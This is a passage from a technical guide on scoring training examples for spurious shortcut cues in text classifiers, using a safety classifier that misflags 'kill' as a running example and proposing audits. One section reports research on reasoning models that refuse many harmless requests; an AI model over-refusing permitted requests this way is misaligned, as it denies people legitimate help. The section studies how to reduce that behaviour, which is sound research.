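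The first factor is how often the word $w$ and the label $y$ occur together. The second is how much more common the label is when the word is present. Suppose we count messages rather than individual words, and 30% of the company's messages are harmful. For "kill" and "harmful", the first factor is 980/20,000 = 0.049 and the second is $\log(0.98/0.30) = 1.18$, so the result is 0.058. A rare word that occurs in ten messages, all of them harmful, predicts the label slightly better than "kill", but its result is only 0.0006. The measure therefore favours common words, which makes sense when looking for rules that a network learns early, but it will miss a rare cue.

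The top 5% of the ranking forms the "head", which in practice contains many function words, negations, numbers and punctuation marks. For each example, Du and colleagues then use Integrated Gradients to find the two words that matter most to the model. If either is in the head, $u$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. By this test, 51% of MNLI examples and 27% of FEVER examples get a 1. (They apply Integrated Gradients only to the classification layers on top of BERT. Each "word" is by then a vector that has already absorbed some of its context, so the attribution to a particular word is looser than it sounds.)

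Each label has its own ranking of words, so the result depends on which one the company uses for the comparison. "Kill" ranks near the top for "harmful" and near the bottom for "harmless". If the company checks each message against the list for that message's label, "kill" counts for the threat but not for the programmer's question. If it merges the lists, the word counts for both.

The other measurement, $v$, compares the model after its first epoch, $f_1$, with the finished model, $f$:

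$$v = \begin{cases}\cos\big(g(f_1(x)),\, g(f(x))\big) & \text{if both pick the same class}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is the list of word attributions, and the cosine is 1 if the relative importance of the words is the same in both snapshots. The idea is that a model learns shortcuts early, so if it reached its answer in the first epoch and still bases it on the same words at the end, the example was probably easy because of a shortcut. But a simple example, such as a threat that is obvious from its first line, could also have a high $v$ without containing a misleading cue.

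Du and colleagues add $u$ and $v$ and rescale the sum to between 0 and 1. If they rescale by halving, an example with $u = 1$ and $v = 0.9$ scores 0.95. When the snapshots' predictions differ, the method sets only $v$ to zero, so with halving an example with $u = 1$ still scores 0.5.

Cross-fitting can spoil this method, which sometimes relies on memorisation. The programmer's question gets $v = 0$ if the early snapshot classifies it as harmful and the finished model, having memorised it, classifies it as harmless. A model that never trained on the question would probably classify it as harmful both times because of the same word, and $v$ would be high. A company that uses held-out snapshots should also set $v$ to zero whenever the final prediction is wrong.

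LTGR's training target is 80% flattened probabilities and 20% hard label. In the example with $b = 0.5$, the target for the correct class is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.83, or about 0.87. The hard label protects only a little against the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of only 0.02 and the score is zero, the target for that class is just 0.22.

### HuaSLIM: subtracting human attention

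A classifier relies on words that are good evidence as well as words that are shortcuts, and LTGR can't tell them apart. In *HuaSLIM*, Ren and Xiong (2023) try to separate them by looking for words that matter to the model but not to a human reader. To estimate how much each word matters to a reader, they use EZ-Reader, a program that simulates eye movements, to predict how long a person would look at it.

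They compute a variant of local mutual information twice, once with the model's attention weights in place of word counts and once with the simulated reading times. After rescaling both lists to between 0 and 1, the score of a word is

$$\frac{I_{\text{model}} - I_{\text{human}}}{I_{\text{model}}}$$

A word with 0.8 on the model's list and 0.2 on the human list scores 0.75, while one with 0.8 and 0.7 scores only 0.125. Because of the division, a word with 0.01 on the model's list and 0 on the human list gets the maximum score of 1, even though the model hardly uses it.

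An example's score is the sum of its shortcut words' scores, again after some rescaling. Ren and Xiong add this sum to the distillation temperature. With logits of 3 and 0, a score of 0.75 raises the temperature from 1 to 1.75 and lowers the teacher's confidence from 0.95 to 0.85. Because the score is a sum, a long message with many shortcut words can get a much higher temperature than a short one that depends entirely on a single word.

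The varying temperature seems to account for most of the improvement. BERT scored 61.5% on HANS with ordinary training, 70.1% with the full method, and 64.2% when the temperature was the same for every example. Without the step that separates shortcuts from good evidence, it scored 66.3%. It is unclear whether reading time indicates good evidence for a safety classifier, since people presumably look at "kill" for as long in a programmer's question as in a threat.

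### DBR: a score that ignores the correct answer

The teacher in *DBR* sees only three words of each example. The score measures how unevenly it spreads its probability over the $K$ classes:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(p_j - \bar p)^2$$

The average $\bar p$ is always $1/K$. The variance is 0.314 for [0.98, 0.01, 0.01], close to the maximum of 0.333 for three classes, but only 0.053 for [0.6, 0.2, 0.2].

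The correct label does not appear in the formula. A teacher that is 98% sure and wrong produces the same score as one that is 98% sure and right, so the threat and the programmer's question score exactly the same. (The label does come in earlier, when the method selects the three words, but that doesn't help to separate the two messages here.)

This would be a serious defect if the score were used for reweighting. It matters less here because the method uses the score as the probability of hiding the three words from the student. The student sees the text both in full and with the words hidden, and the loss penalizes differences between its two predictions. Hiding "kill" in the programmer's question is useful because the rest of the sentence still shows that it is about software. Hiding it in a short threat may leave no other sign of the threat, and the penalty then pushes the student to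 ignore real evidence.

The second step is harder to defend. It rescales the variances within each training batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which makes an example's score depend on the rest of its batch. The example with a confidence of 0.98 scores 0.96 in a batch where the other confidences range from 0.60 to 0.99, but 0.66 in one where they range from 0.96 to 0.99 (if the remaining probability is split evenly between the two other classes). Every batch also contains an example whose words the method always hides and one whose words it never hides, even if their confidences are nearly equal. Rescaling over the whole training set would avoid this with no extra computation.

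### Scores from hard predictions

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, build a whole method on the hard predictions of a single teacher. They train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps and collect its mistakes on the training data in an "error set":

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

A second model then trains on the same data, with every example in the error set (those the first model misclassified) repeated $\lambda$ times. The first model's training has to stop early, because if it memorised the data, the error set would be empty.

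Suppose the company's teacher misclassifies only the 20 harmless messages with "kill". Repeating each of them 49 times gives 980 copies, as many as there are harmful messages with the word, so "kill" no longer predicts whether a message is harmful. A real teacher makes other mistakes. At 95% accuracy the error set contains 1,000 messages, and repeating all of them 49 times gives 49,000 copies against 19,000 other messages. The student would then learn mostly from unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled messages. These get the same right-or-wrong score as the 20 that matter, so $\lambda$ has to be a compromise.

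Still, the method works surprisingly well. Liu and colleagues tested it on two image datasets, on MNLI with negation as the cue, and on CivilComments, where mentions of demographic groups are correlated with the label "toxic". Compared with ordinary training, the method raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 16.2 points on average but lowered overall accuracy by 4.2 points. The gains depended on having group labels in a validation set.

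The graded alternative they compared it with comes from *Learning from Failure*, which weights each example by

$$W = \frac{\log p_B}{\log p_B + \log p_D}$$

where $p_B$ and $p_D$ are the probabilities that the biased teacher and the student give to the correct label. If the student is at 0.5, an example on which the teacher is at 0.05 gets a weight of 0.81, and one on which it is at 0.95 gets 0.07. This uses much more information than right or wrong, yet Liu and colleagues got better results with the error set. The comparison doesn't settle which kind of score is better, since *Learning from Failure* trains both models at the same time and keeps changing the weights, which can make training unstable. It does suggest that a finer score is no guarantee of a better student.

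AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced as a filter for a large set of reasoning problems, gets a finer score by using many teachers. They are simple linear classifiers, so training a lot of them is cheap. Le Bras and colleagues call the result the "predictability score" of an example. In practice, it is a simple fraction:

$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{number of correct held-out predictions for } i}{\text{number of held-out predictions for } i}$$

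With five held-out predictions, the fraction can take only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It is also noisy. If such teachers get a message right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the message will score 1 in about a third of cases and 0.6 or less in about a quarter.

Only teachers that did not train on a message count towards its score, and there can be far fewer of them than there are teachers in total. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* uses 20 classifiers and an 80% cut-off. If each classifier trained on 80% of the data, an average example would have only four held-out predictions, and all four would have to be correct for it to pass the cut-off. The company's five folds give each message just one held-out prediction. To get five, the company would have to run the whole procedure with five different shuffles, for a total of 25 training runs.

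The fraction of held-out teachers that predict the correct label measures whether a prediction survives a change of training data, which one model's confidence does not. It is also unaffected by overconfident teachers. But it ignores how confident the correct predictions are, so a message scores 1 whether every teacher gets it right with a confidence of 0.55 or 0.99. Where confidence is available, the company can instead average the probability of the correct label over the held-out teachers. This needs no extra model runs and reflects both the teachers' confidence and whether the prediction survives a change of training data.

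### Sebra: scoring by the order of learning

The methods described so far compute the score from one or two fixed points in training. In *Sebra*, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) instead use the order in which a network learns the examples. They rank each example by the epoch in which the probability of its correct label first passes a threshold. They assume that the harder an example is to learn, the fewer misleading cues it contains.

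Ordinary training produces a poor ranking, so the method changes training in two ways. One is to remove each example permanently once it passes the threshold. Kappiyath and colleagues explain this with photographs of cows in daylight on grass and camels at night in the desert. The network first separates the animals by background. Once the photographs it has learned to classify this way are removed, it uses the lighting, and then the animals themselves.

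The second intervention is a weight $u$ on each remaining example. It minimises

$$u L + \beta(u \ln u - u)$$

where $L = -\ln p$ is the usual loss and $\beta$ is a constant (unrelated to the one in SoftLE). Setting the derivative to zero gives $L + \beta \ln u = 0$, and therefore

$$u = e^{-L/\beta} = p^{1/\beta}$$

Examples that are already easy for the network thus get more weight. With $\beta = 0.5$, an example at $p = 0.9$ gets a weight of 0.81, and one at $p = 0.1$ gets 0.01. Ordinary training pushes on the logit of the correct class in proportion to $1-p$, so it pushes nine times harder on the difficult example. Weighted training reverses this ratio and pushes nine times harder on the easy one, so the network finishes learning one cue before it starts on the next.

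To check the ranking, Kappiyath and colleagues used UrbanCars, a set of car images in which both the background and a second object usually match the type of car. The images are labelled for both cues, so the ranking can be compared with a known order. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. Tau was 0.12 with ordinary training, 0.79 after dropping the learned examples, and 0.85 after also adding the weights. Ignoring ties, 0.85 means that about 92% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 56% at 0.12. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, tau was 0.69 with both changes and 0.14 with ordinary training.

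The evidence for text is weaker. On MNLI, a student trained with the ranking reached 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 69.1% for Just Train Twice and 66.8% for ordinary training. However, there was no known correct order to compare the ranking with.

Dropping examples could also distort the company's ranking. Once the network has learned the 980 harmful messages with "kill" and they have left the training set, only the 20 harmless messages with the word remain, so "kill" now perfectly predicts "harmless". The network may learn this reversed rule quickly, and the 20 messages would then rank higher than they should. Their positions are worth checking before the company uses the ranking.

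### Correcting the teacher's confidence

Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence doesn't match how often they are right. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that a badly calibrated cue-only teacher can damage the student.

Their result concerns methods that use the teacher's probabilities directly. One of these is to weight each example by $1/p$, where $p$ is the teacher's probability for the correct label. Another is a "product of experts", which multiplies the probabilities of teacher and student during training and compares the product with the label. In both cases, the ideal student ends up with

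$$p_{\text{student}}(y) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}$$

The numerator is the true probability of the label given the whole input, including the cue. Dividing by the teacher's probability is supposed to remove the cue's contribution.

Suppose that harmful and harmless messages are equally common and that 80% of the messages with a certain cue are harmful. For one particular message with that cue, the true probability of "harmful" is 0.9. A well-calibrated teacher gives 0.8. Dividing the true probabilities by the teacher's gives 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for "harmful" and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for "harmless", which normalize to a student probability of 69% for "harmful". If an overconfident teacher gives 0.95 instead, the ratios are 0.9/0.95 ≈ 0.95 and 0.1/0.05 = 2, and the student's probability falls to 32%. The student now answers "harmless" because the division removed more influence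 than the cue actually had.

Xiong and colleagues prove that once the calibration error is above a threshold, any further increase makes the student agree less often with the rule it should have learned. They also prove that the student departs from the best answer on ordinary data exactly when the teacher's probability for that answer is higher than the true probability, as in the example, where the teacher gives 0.95 and the true probability is 0.9. The theory assumes that the cue and the meaning are independent of each other within each class. This assumption is doubtful for harmful text, since threats containing "kill" probably differ from other harmful messages in more than that one word.

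The proposed remedy is to calibrate the teacher before using it. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number $T$, chosen to minimise the usual loss. With $T = 2$, logits of 3 and 0 give a confidence of 0.82 instead of 0.95. The teacher's predicted classes stay the same. A more flexible method, Dirichlet calibration, applies a linear transformation to the logarithms of the probabilities. It can correct each class separately and can change the predicted class.

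On FEVER, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error of a claim-only teacher from 7.1 to 6.2 percentage points, and Dirichlet calibration lowered it to 1.7. With a product of experts, the student's accuracy on the first symmetric set rose from 62.0% to 63.3% with temperature scaling and to 65.9% with Dirichlet calibration. On HANS, with a teacher that follows word overlap, the student's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1% with temperature scaling and to 70.7% with Dirichlet calibration.

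Dirichlet calibration also made the teachers more accurate, so its gains are not entirely due to better calibration. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test, but it helped by only about a point, and identical runs on HANS varied by more than that. One of the four training methods did worse on HANS with a calibrated teacher, though it has an extra trainable component that the theory doesn't cover. Xiong and colleagues also found no consistent improvement on images.

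The theorems don't apply to SoftLE or LTGR, but calibration can change their scores too. Logits of 3 and 0 give a confidence of 0.95 and a SoftLE score of 0.36. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ lowers the confidence to 0.82, which is below the threshold, and the score disappears. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore only meaningful for a particular teacher and calibration. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the messages, so a company that only wants to review the highest-scoring 5% can skip it.

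If the company does calibrate, it should choose $T$ on held-out predictions, because the teacher's high confidence looks justified on messages it has memorised, and a $T$ chosen on those messages would be too low.

Calibration is compatible with the advice to pick a weak teacher that is often wrong but almost always confident, because you can calibrate the teacher after picking it. Xiong and colleagues did this on MNLI. With a product of experts, Dirichlet calibration of the weak teacher raised the student's accuracy from 69.0% to 70.7% on HANS and from 80.7% to 82.3% on ordinary MNLI examples.

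## Checking that the scores track shortcuts

The main objection to teacher-based scores is that they may measure how easy an example is rather than how strongly it invites a shortcut. A teacher may give one message a score of 0.98 because it contains "kill", and another the same score because it describes a planned murder in plain words. Training on the first message rewards the student for relying on the cue. The second is just easy, and a company that gives it less weight makes less use of one of its clearest examples.

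### Easy examples and cue-driven examples

The evidence from He and colleagues, whose teacher was confident about 90% of ordinary FEVER examples and 80% of those in the symmetric sets, doesn't settle the matter. Suppose someone picks an example from one of the two groups at random. Learning that it passed SoftLE's 0.9 threshold raises the probability that it is an ordinary one from 50% to just 53%. (Failing is more informative and lowers the probability to 33%.)

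The comparison is also limited because high confidence on the symmetric sets doesn't distinguish a teacher that relies on the claim's wording from one that understands the evidence. A teacher that judged by the wording alone would be just as confident as before but wrong half the time, while one that understood the evidence could be equally confident and right.

The errors are more informative. The same BERT model was right on 85.6% of ordinary FEVER examples and 55.1% of the first symmetric set. If 80% of its answers on the symmetric set were confident, at least 31% of those confident answers must have been wrong. On ordinary examples, at most 16% of its confident answers were wrong. This is fairly good evidence that the teacher follows cues, and another reason to base the score on the probability of the correct label. It doesn't separate the examples the teacher got right because of a cue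 from those that were easy anyway.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, took MNLI and FEVER examples that both a teacher and an ordinary full-input BERT classifier got right. They removed one word at a time and recorded how much each removal lowered each model's logit for the correct class. If the two models' lists of drops had a low cosine similarity, the models had relied on different words. Two annotators judged 1,000 examples to set the cut-off, and their judgments closely matched the cosine.

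On MNLI, the teacher and the full classifier relied on different words in 32% of the easy examples, whether the teacher was a hypothesis-only BERT or TinyBERT. On FEVER, the share was about a third with a claim-only teacher and close to half with TinyBERT. In one MNLI example, the teacher answered "contradiction" mostly because of "never", while the full classifier also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. The example contained a cue but was easy even without it.

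These figures are rough. Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out that where the classifier used different evidence from the teacher, that evidence may have been another cue. The comparison with the hypothesis-only teacher also ignores the words of the premise, so a classifier that relied mainly on the premise could still count as similar to the teacher. The difference varied by label too. On FEVER, the classifier departed from the teacher most often on supported claims and least often on refuted ones. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest down-weighting supported claims less, and the company could likewise check its harmful and harmless messages separately.

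### When ease is suspicious

Research on training dynamics helps show when to suspect that an easy example relies on a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network adopts a cue only when the cue is easier to learn than the real task. They stacked pairs of images, with the real signal on the bottom and a cue that matched the label perfectly in training on top.

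When the cue was a handwritten digit and the real signal was a piece of clothing, the network learned the digit. Its accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing, when the digit was blanked out. The network ignored the cue when it was a photograph of a plane or a car, which is harder to recognise than clothing, and still reached 99% accuracy without it. Both cues predicted the label equally well, so their correlation with the label was not enough to predict which one the network would use.

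Murali and colleagues measure difficulty by prediction depth, the earliest layer from which all later layers give the same answer. They inserted a white patch into images of Japanese characters, in a different position for each character. The average depth fell from about 5 to 1.1, lower than for ordinary digits, although the characters are harder to read. The network then got only about 8% of the unpatched images right.

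Chest X-rays contain a real example of a shortcut. Collapsed lungs are hard even for radiologists to spot, but a network classified many of the images in its early layers. It was partly detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The probability that the network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one was 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they didn't.

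When the teacher finds an example easy that ought to be hard, that is a warning sign. The murder plan should be easy, but a polite request for advice on finding out a neighbour's daily routine should be hard, because it could be innocent. If the teacher is 99% sure that the request is harmful, somebody should look for a cue. A person has to judge how hard each example ought to be, because the score can't show that.

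Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a more precise condition. They analyse a simplified network in which every example has a real feature of strength $\beta^c$ and a cue of strength $\beta^s$. The cue matches the label in a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. The cue dominates early training if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

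For a while, the expected loss is below $\log 2$ (about 0.69, the loss of a fifty-fifty guess between two classes) on every example where the cue matches the label, and above it on every example where they differ. This holds however strong the real feature is, provided the cue is sufficiently stronger. The cue must be about 4% stronger than the real feature if it matches the label 98% of the time, and five times as strong if it matches 60% of the time.

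So an early teacher can sort examples by cue rather than by how easy they are, if the cue is reliable and easy enough. The company can't tell from the scores whether it is.

Fazla and Hashemi compute two scores for each example, one from each of two models. They train the first model to concentrate on the examples it already fits well, so it learns mainly the shortcut cue. They then train the second in a product of experts with the first, which pushes it towards the real feature. Each score is the example's loss under one model, summed over training.

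A murder plan containing "kill" should be easy for both models, while a threat recognisable only by that word should be easy for only the first. A single score does not separate these cases. On Waterbirds, training an ordinary model on 10% of the data, selected with both scores, raised worst-group accuracy by 11.3 points.

Confidence late in training is harder to interpret. In experiments with simple yes-or-no features, *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that a network can keep large weights on a strongly correlated cue even after it has confidently learned the real feature. A teacher may therefore detect the murder plan and still rely partly on the word "kill".

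### Students trained with the scores

Most papers on shortcut scores test them indirectly, by training a student with the scores and checking whether it does better on a challenge set. This table shows accuracy in percent with ordinary training and then with the scores.

| Method | Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric v1 | Symmetric v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftLE | BERT | 84.5 → 81.2 | 62.4 → 68.1 | 85.6 → 87.5 | 55.1 → 60.3 | 62.2 → 66.9 |
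| SoftLE | RoBERTa | – | – | 88.1 → 87.9 | 59.2 → 63.2 | 64.7 → 67.5 |
| LTGR | BERT | 84.2 → 84.4 | 52.2 → 58.0 | 85.1 → 85.5 | 54.0 → 57.9 | 62.4 → 65.0 |
| LTGR | DistilBERT | 82.4 → 83.2 | 53.8 → 55.9 | 85.6 → 86.2 | 55.0 → 56.5 | 62.4 → 64.3 |
| DBR | BERT | 84.5 → 84.5 | 62.4 → 68.6 | 85.6 → 86.4 | 55.1 → 59.2 | 63.1 → 66.4 |

Accuracy rose in every challenge-set column, and that consistency is the best thing about these otherwise dated results. The models have roughly 70 to 125 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a current language model's size, and even after the gains they were far less accurate on the challenge sets than on ordinary examples.

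A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS. LTGR's BERT started barely above that and finished at 58.0%, below the 62.4% that He and colleagues report for ordinary BERT. Du and colleagues put an extra recurrent network on top of BERT and acknowledge that it may have made the shortcuts worse. LTGR's improvement may therefore come partly from correcting a problem that the extra network caused.

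SoftLE gained 5.7 points on HANS but lost 3.3 on MNLI. In He and colleagues' own comparison, confidence regularisation did better on both, scoring 69.1% on HANS and 84.3% on MNLI. SoftLE did better on FEVER.

A bigger problem is that HANS accuracy varies a lot by chance. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. But in one of the six main categories of HANS, where the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but doesn't follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

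That category makes up a sixth of HANS, so it alone can shift the overall result by about eight points, more than any gain in the table. SoftLE's drop on MNLI is nearly three times the whole range McCoy and colleagues saw in 100 runs, so it is much less likely to be due to chance than the gain on HANS.

They kept BERT's pre-trained weights the same throughout. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated the pre-training as well and found that this alone can shift accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS by nearly 20 points.

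LTGR's figures are averages of three runs, which makes them more reliable. The ordinary BERT figures for SoftLE and DBR match to the decimal in four of the five columns, including HANS, even though *DBR* says it used a different MNLI development set (the one with text from other sources). Two separately trained models are unlikely to match so closely on HANS, so the two papers probably share a baseline. If so, at least one student is being compared with a baseline that someone else trained.

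The symmetric sets are less erratic but small. The first has about 700 pairs, so SoftLE's gain of 5.2 points on it amounts to some 37 pairs. Half of that gain also depended on training the student on hard labels for the first two epochs. Without them, its accuracy was 57.7% instead of 60.3%. The shortcut scores were the same in both runs, so the student's accuracy is a poor measure of their quality.

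### The shuffled-score control

Even a large, repeatable gain might not depend on which examples got high scores. SoftLE and LTGR both make the training labels less extreme, and that alone could change how a student behaves. To test this, researchers can randomly shuffle the scores among the examples before training the student. This keeps the average and spread of the scores the same but removes any link between the scores and the examples.

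Du and colleagues ran this control for LTGR with BERT on MNLI. They tested the students on both HANS and MNLI-hard, the part of the MNLI test data that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

| Training | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 |
| LTGR with shuffled scores | 84.18 | 73.66 | 55.28 |
| LTGR with real scores | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 |

On HANS, LTGR gained 5.86 points with the real scores and 3.11 with the shuffled ones, so about half of the gain did not require correct scores. Du and colleagues don't discuss this. They point instead to MNLI-hard, where the real scores raised accuracy by 1.74 points and the shuffled ones lowered it by 1.72. The MNLI-hard result is better evidence for their method because it shows that the scores carry some information about which examples can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

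A likely reason meaningless scores help on HANS is that the ordinary model predicts "entailment" almost every time. Anything that slightly lowers its confidence in that answer will change some close decisions, many of them on pairs where "entailment" was wrong.

The split into halves is uncertain. McCoy and colleagues found a HANS category where accuracy varies between runs enough to give overall HANS accuracy a standard deviation of about two points. If LTGR's runs vary as much, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the real scores gave accuracy only 2.75 points higher than the shuffled ones. Eight runs of each would reduce the standard error to one point.

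*DBR* includes a similar control, although the paper doesn't describe it as one. Its "hard mask" version ignores the scores and hides the three suspect words in every example. This version reached 67.4% on HANS, compared with 68.6% with the scores and 62.4% for ordinary BERT, so about four fifths of the gain came from hiding the words regardless of score. Results were similar on PAWS, a challenge set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, where accuracy rose from 33.5% to 41.2% without the scores and 41.8% with them.

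On the first symmetric set, the result was the opposite. The version without scores stayed at 55.1%, the same as ordinary BERT, while the version with scores reached 59.2%. Part of this difference may come from how often the method hides words rather than which examples it hides them in. A cleaner control would hide words equally often but in randomly chosen examples.

Some methods for answering questions about images train the model to look at the regions that people consider important. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) ran this kind of test on them. It replaced the human importance scores with random numbers and got similar improvements, even when the numbers changed every epoch, so the human scores did not explain the improvements.

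For a safety classifier, the company should shuffle the harmful messages' scores among themselves, and do the same for the harmless ones, so that each class keeps its average score. Suppose harmful messages score higher on average. If the company gives high-scoring messages less weight, the harmful class as a whole loses weight, and the student will answer "harmless" more often. It will then raise fewer false alarms about programmers' questions even if the scores within each class are meaningless. Shuffling across the whole dataset would remove this difference between the classes, making the real scores look more useful by comparison than they are.

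### Tests on larger models

Recent work on larger models deals with the same problem but mostly scores something other than training examples. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, trained reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Their method scores each word of a request by hiding it and measuring how much the model's probability of refusing changes. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests that contain the highest-scoring words, and these go into the training data.

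One check compares the highest-scoring words with randomly chosen ones. After ordinary safety training, a 7-billion-parameter model refused 48.7% of harmless requests, averaged over three test sets. Adding harmless requests built around the highest-scoring words lowered this to 28.0%, and using random words lowered it to 35.3%. Random words therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement, though some will have been sensitive words by chance, so the comparison slightly understates the benefit of the scores. The scores made more difference to safety. The model withstood 90.2% of harmful requests before the additions, 85.9% with the high-scoring words and 80.2% with the random ones.

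In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) removed part of the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, so they didn't score examples either. In three instruction-tuned models, this shrank the accuracy gap due to shortcuts, by up to a factor of five on CivilComments. They also removed randomly chosen parts of the change, to rule out the possibility that any simplification would have the same effect.

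Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) score training examples in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* and check the scores against known answers. Their model has only 3.2 million parameters, and the data are synthetic. In one task, the model has to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, but 70% of the training examples follow a simpler rule based only on the first number.

Their "ShortcutScore" uses no teacher. It is high if learning from an example would not help on a shortcut-free validation set, or if the example mostly teaches the model the final answer rather than the reasoning steps. The score correlated at 0.67 with the true rate of shortcut examples. As a detector, it reached an F1 of 0.64, where F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are in fact shortcut examples with the share of all shortcut examples that the method finds. Flagging every example with a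 confidence above 0.90 did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.69.

Both figures are poor. Since 70% of the examples follow the shortcut, flagging all of them would give a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} \approx 0.82$$

Yet the student's accuracy on examples that contradict the shortcut rose from 19.4% to 87.9%. A simpler version of the method, which only reweighted the examples, detected shortcuts much better (0.85) but produced a much less accurate student (40.1%). Here the method that was worst at detecting shortcuts produced the best student, which is a strong reason to test scores directly instead of inferring their quality from the student's accuracy.

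### Learning order and planted cues

Du and colleagues tested the scores more directly in two ways. In the first test, they split the MNLI training set into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half. They trained a model for one epoch on one half and then the other, measuring its validation accuracy ten times. When the high-scoring half came first, accuracy rose quickly, then fell when the model moved on to the low-scoring half.

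Du and colleagues' result would also appear if the score measured how easy an example is, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that the score faithfully reflects the shortcut degree. They even label the two halves "easy" and "hard" in the caption of their graph. The validation set has the same cues as the training set, so accuracy rises whether the model is learning a shortcut or the real task. The low-scoring half probably also contains most of the wrong labels, which would lower accuracy regardless of the cues. The test is also somewhat circular, because part of LTGR's score depends on whether the model's prediction had already settled after the first epoch.

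The test would be more useful if the company trained on the high-scoring messages first and tracked accuracy on two sets, ordinary messages and messages that contradict the cue. If the high-scoring messages are merely easy, accuracy should rise on both sets. If they teach a shortcut, accuracy should rise on the ordinary messages and fall on those that contradict the cue.

In the second test, Du and colleagues planted their own cue by putting an unusual quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10% of the MNLI training examples labelled "entailment". They also added the mark to every example in MNLI-hard. An ordinarily trained DistilBERT answered "entailment" every time. When trained with LTGR, it got 30% of the contradictions and 18% of the neutral pairs right, and its accuracy on unmarked MNLI examples hardly changed.

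This is a real improvement, although the student still got most of the marked pairs wrong. The test measures only the student. Du and colleagues knew which training examples contained the mark, so they could have tested the score directly by checking whether those examples had higher scores than the rest.

Planting a cue is the cleanest answer to the objection about ease, because the added mark doesn't change the text's meaning. If a message's score rises after the mark is added, the message hasn't become easier to understand, so the teacher must be responding to the mark. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) has a good design to copy. It adds a pattern to between 0 and 5,000 images of one class and measures the effect at each number. The run with zero is important because it shows how much the results vary without a planted pattern.

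### A checklist for the company

It helps to plot the scores before running any of these checks. *Fighting Bias with Bias* (2023) warns that a model trained on part of the input can fit its own training data so well that almost every example looks biased. If nearly all the scores are close to 1, the teacher has probably memorised the messages, and cross-fitting should be done before the other checks.

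1. **Plant a cue.** Add a meaningless mark such as "[ref 7]" to 490 harmful messages and 10 harmless ones, which gives it the same 98% match as "kill". Retrain the five teachers and compare each message's score with its score before. The 490 should rise and the 10 should fall, by clearly more than the scores of unmarked messages move. The harmful messages should come from the whole range of scores, since one that is already at 0.99 has no room to rise. Then repeat the test with 98 and 2 messages, and with none, to see how rare a cue the teacher can detect. Passing shows that the method can find a cue of this kind, not that it has found all the cues in the data.

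2. **Shuffle the scores.** Train students with the real scores and with scores shuffled within each class, using at least eight random seeds for each. Test them on cue-contradicting messages such as the programmer's question. The benefit of the scores is the difference between these two groups of students, and the comparison with ordinary training is secondary.

3. **Read the top and bottom 50.** Mix the 100 messages, hide the scores and give them to two readers. For each message, they should answer two separate questions: does it contain a surface feature that points to its label, and would a careful reader find the label obvious anyway? The first should be true more often of the top 50. If the top 50 differ only on the second, the score is measuring ease. The bottom 50 will include wrong labels as well as cue-contradicting messages, so the readers should mark those separately. With samples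 this small, only large differences count. A result of 60% against 30% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

4. **Change the seed.** Train the teachers again with different random seeds and a different division into folds, then compare the highest-scoring 1,000 messages from each run. Two random selections of that size would have about 50 messages in common, so an overlap of 100 would mean that the ranking is mostly noise. A large overlap is necessary but proves little, because easy messages tend to stay easy from one run to the next. In the 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues, every single model was right on the same 6,526 of 9,815 ordinary MNLI examples, while their results on HANS were wildly different.

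## Testing whether a safety classifier follows surface cues

The company needs a test set and some edited texts to find out whether its finished classifier flags the programmer's question because of the word "kill". The cue-only teacher is still useful here because, on the texts it gets wrong, a classifier that follows the cue will make a different decision from one that answers correctly.

### The audit in order

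1. **Name the suspected cues.** Words that occur mostly under one label are obvious candidates, as are length, formatting and source. Reading a few dozen of the classifier's false alarms may suggest others.
2. **Train a cue-only teacher on them.** Use cross-fitting if the test texts come from the company's labelled data, and make sure that the classifier under test has not trained on them.
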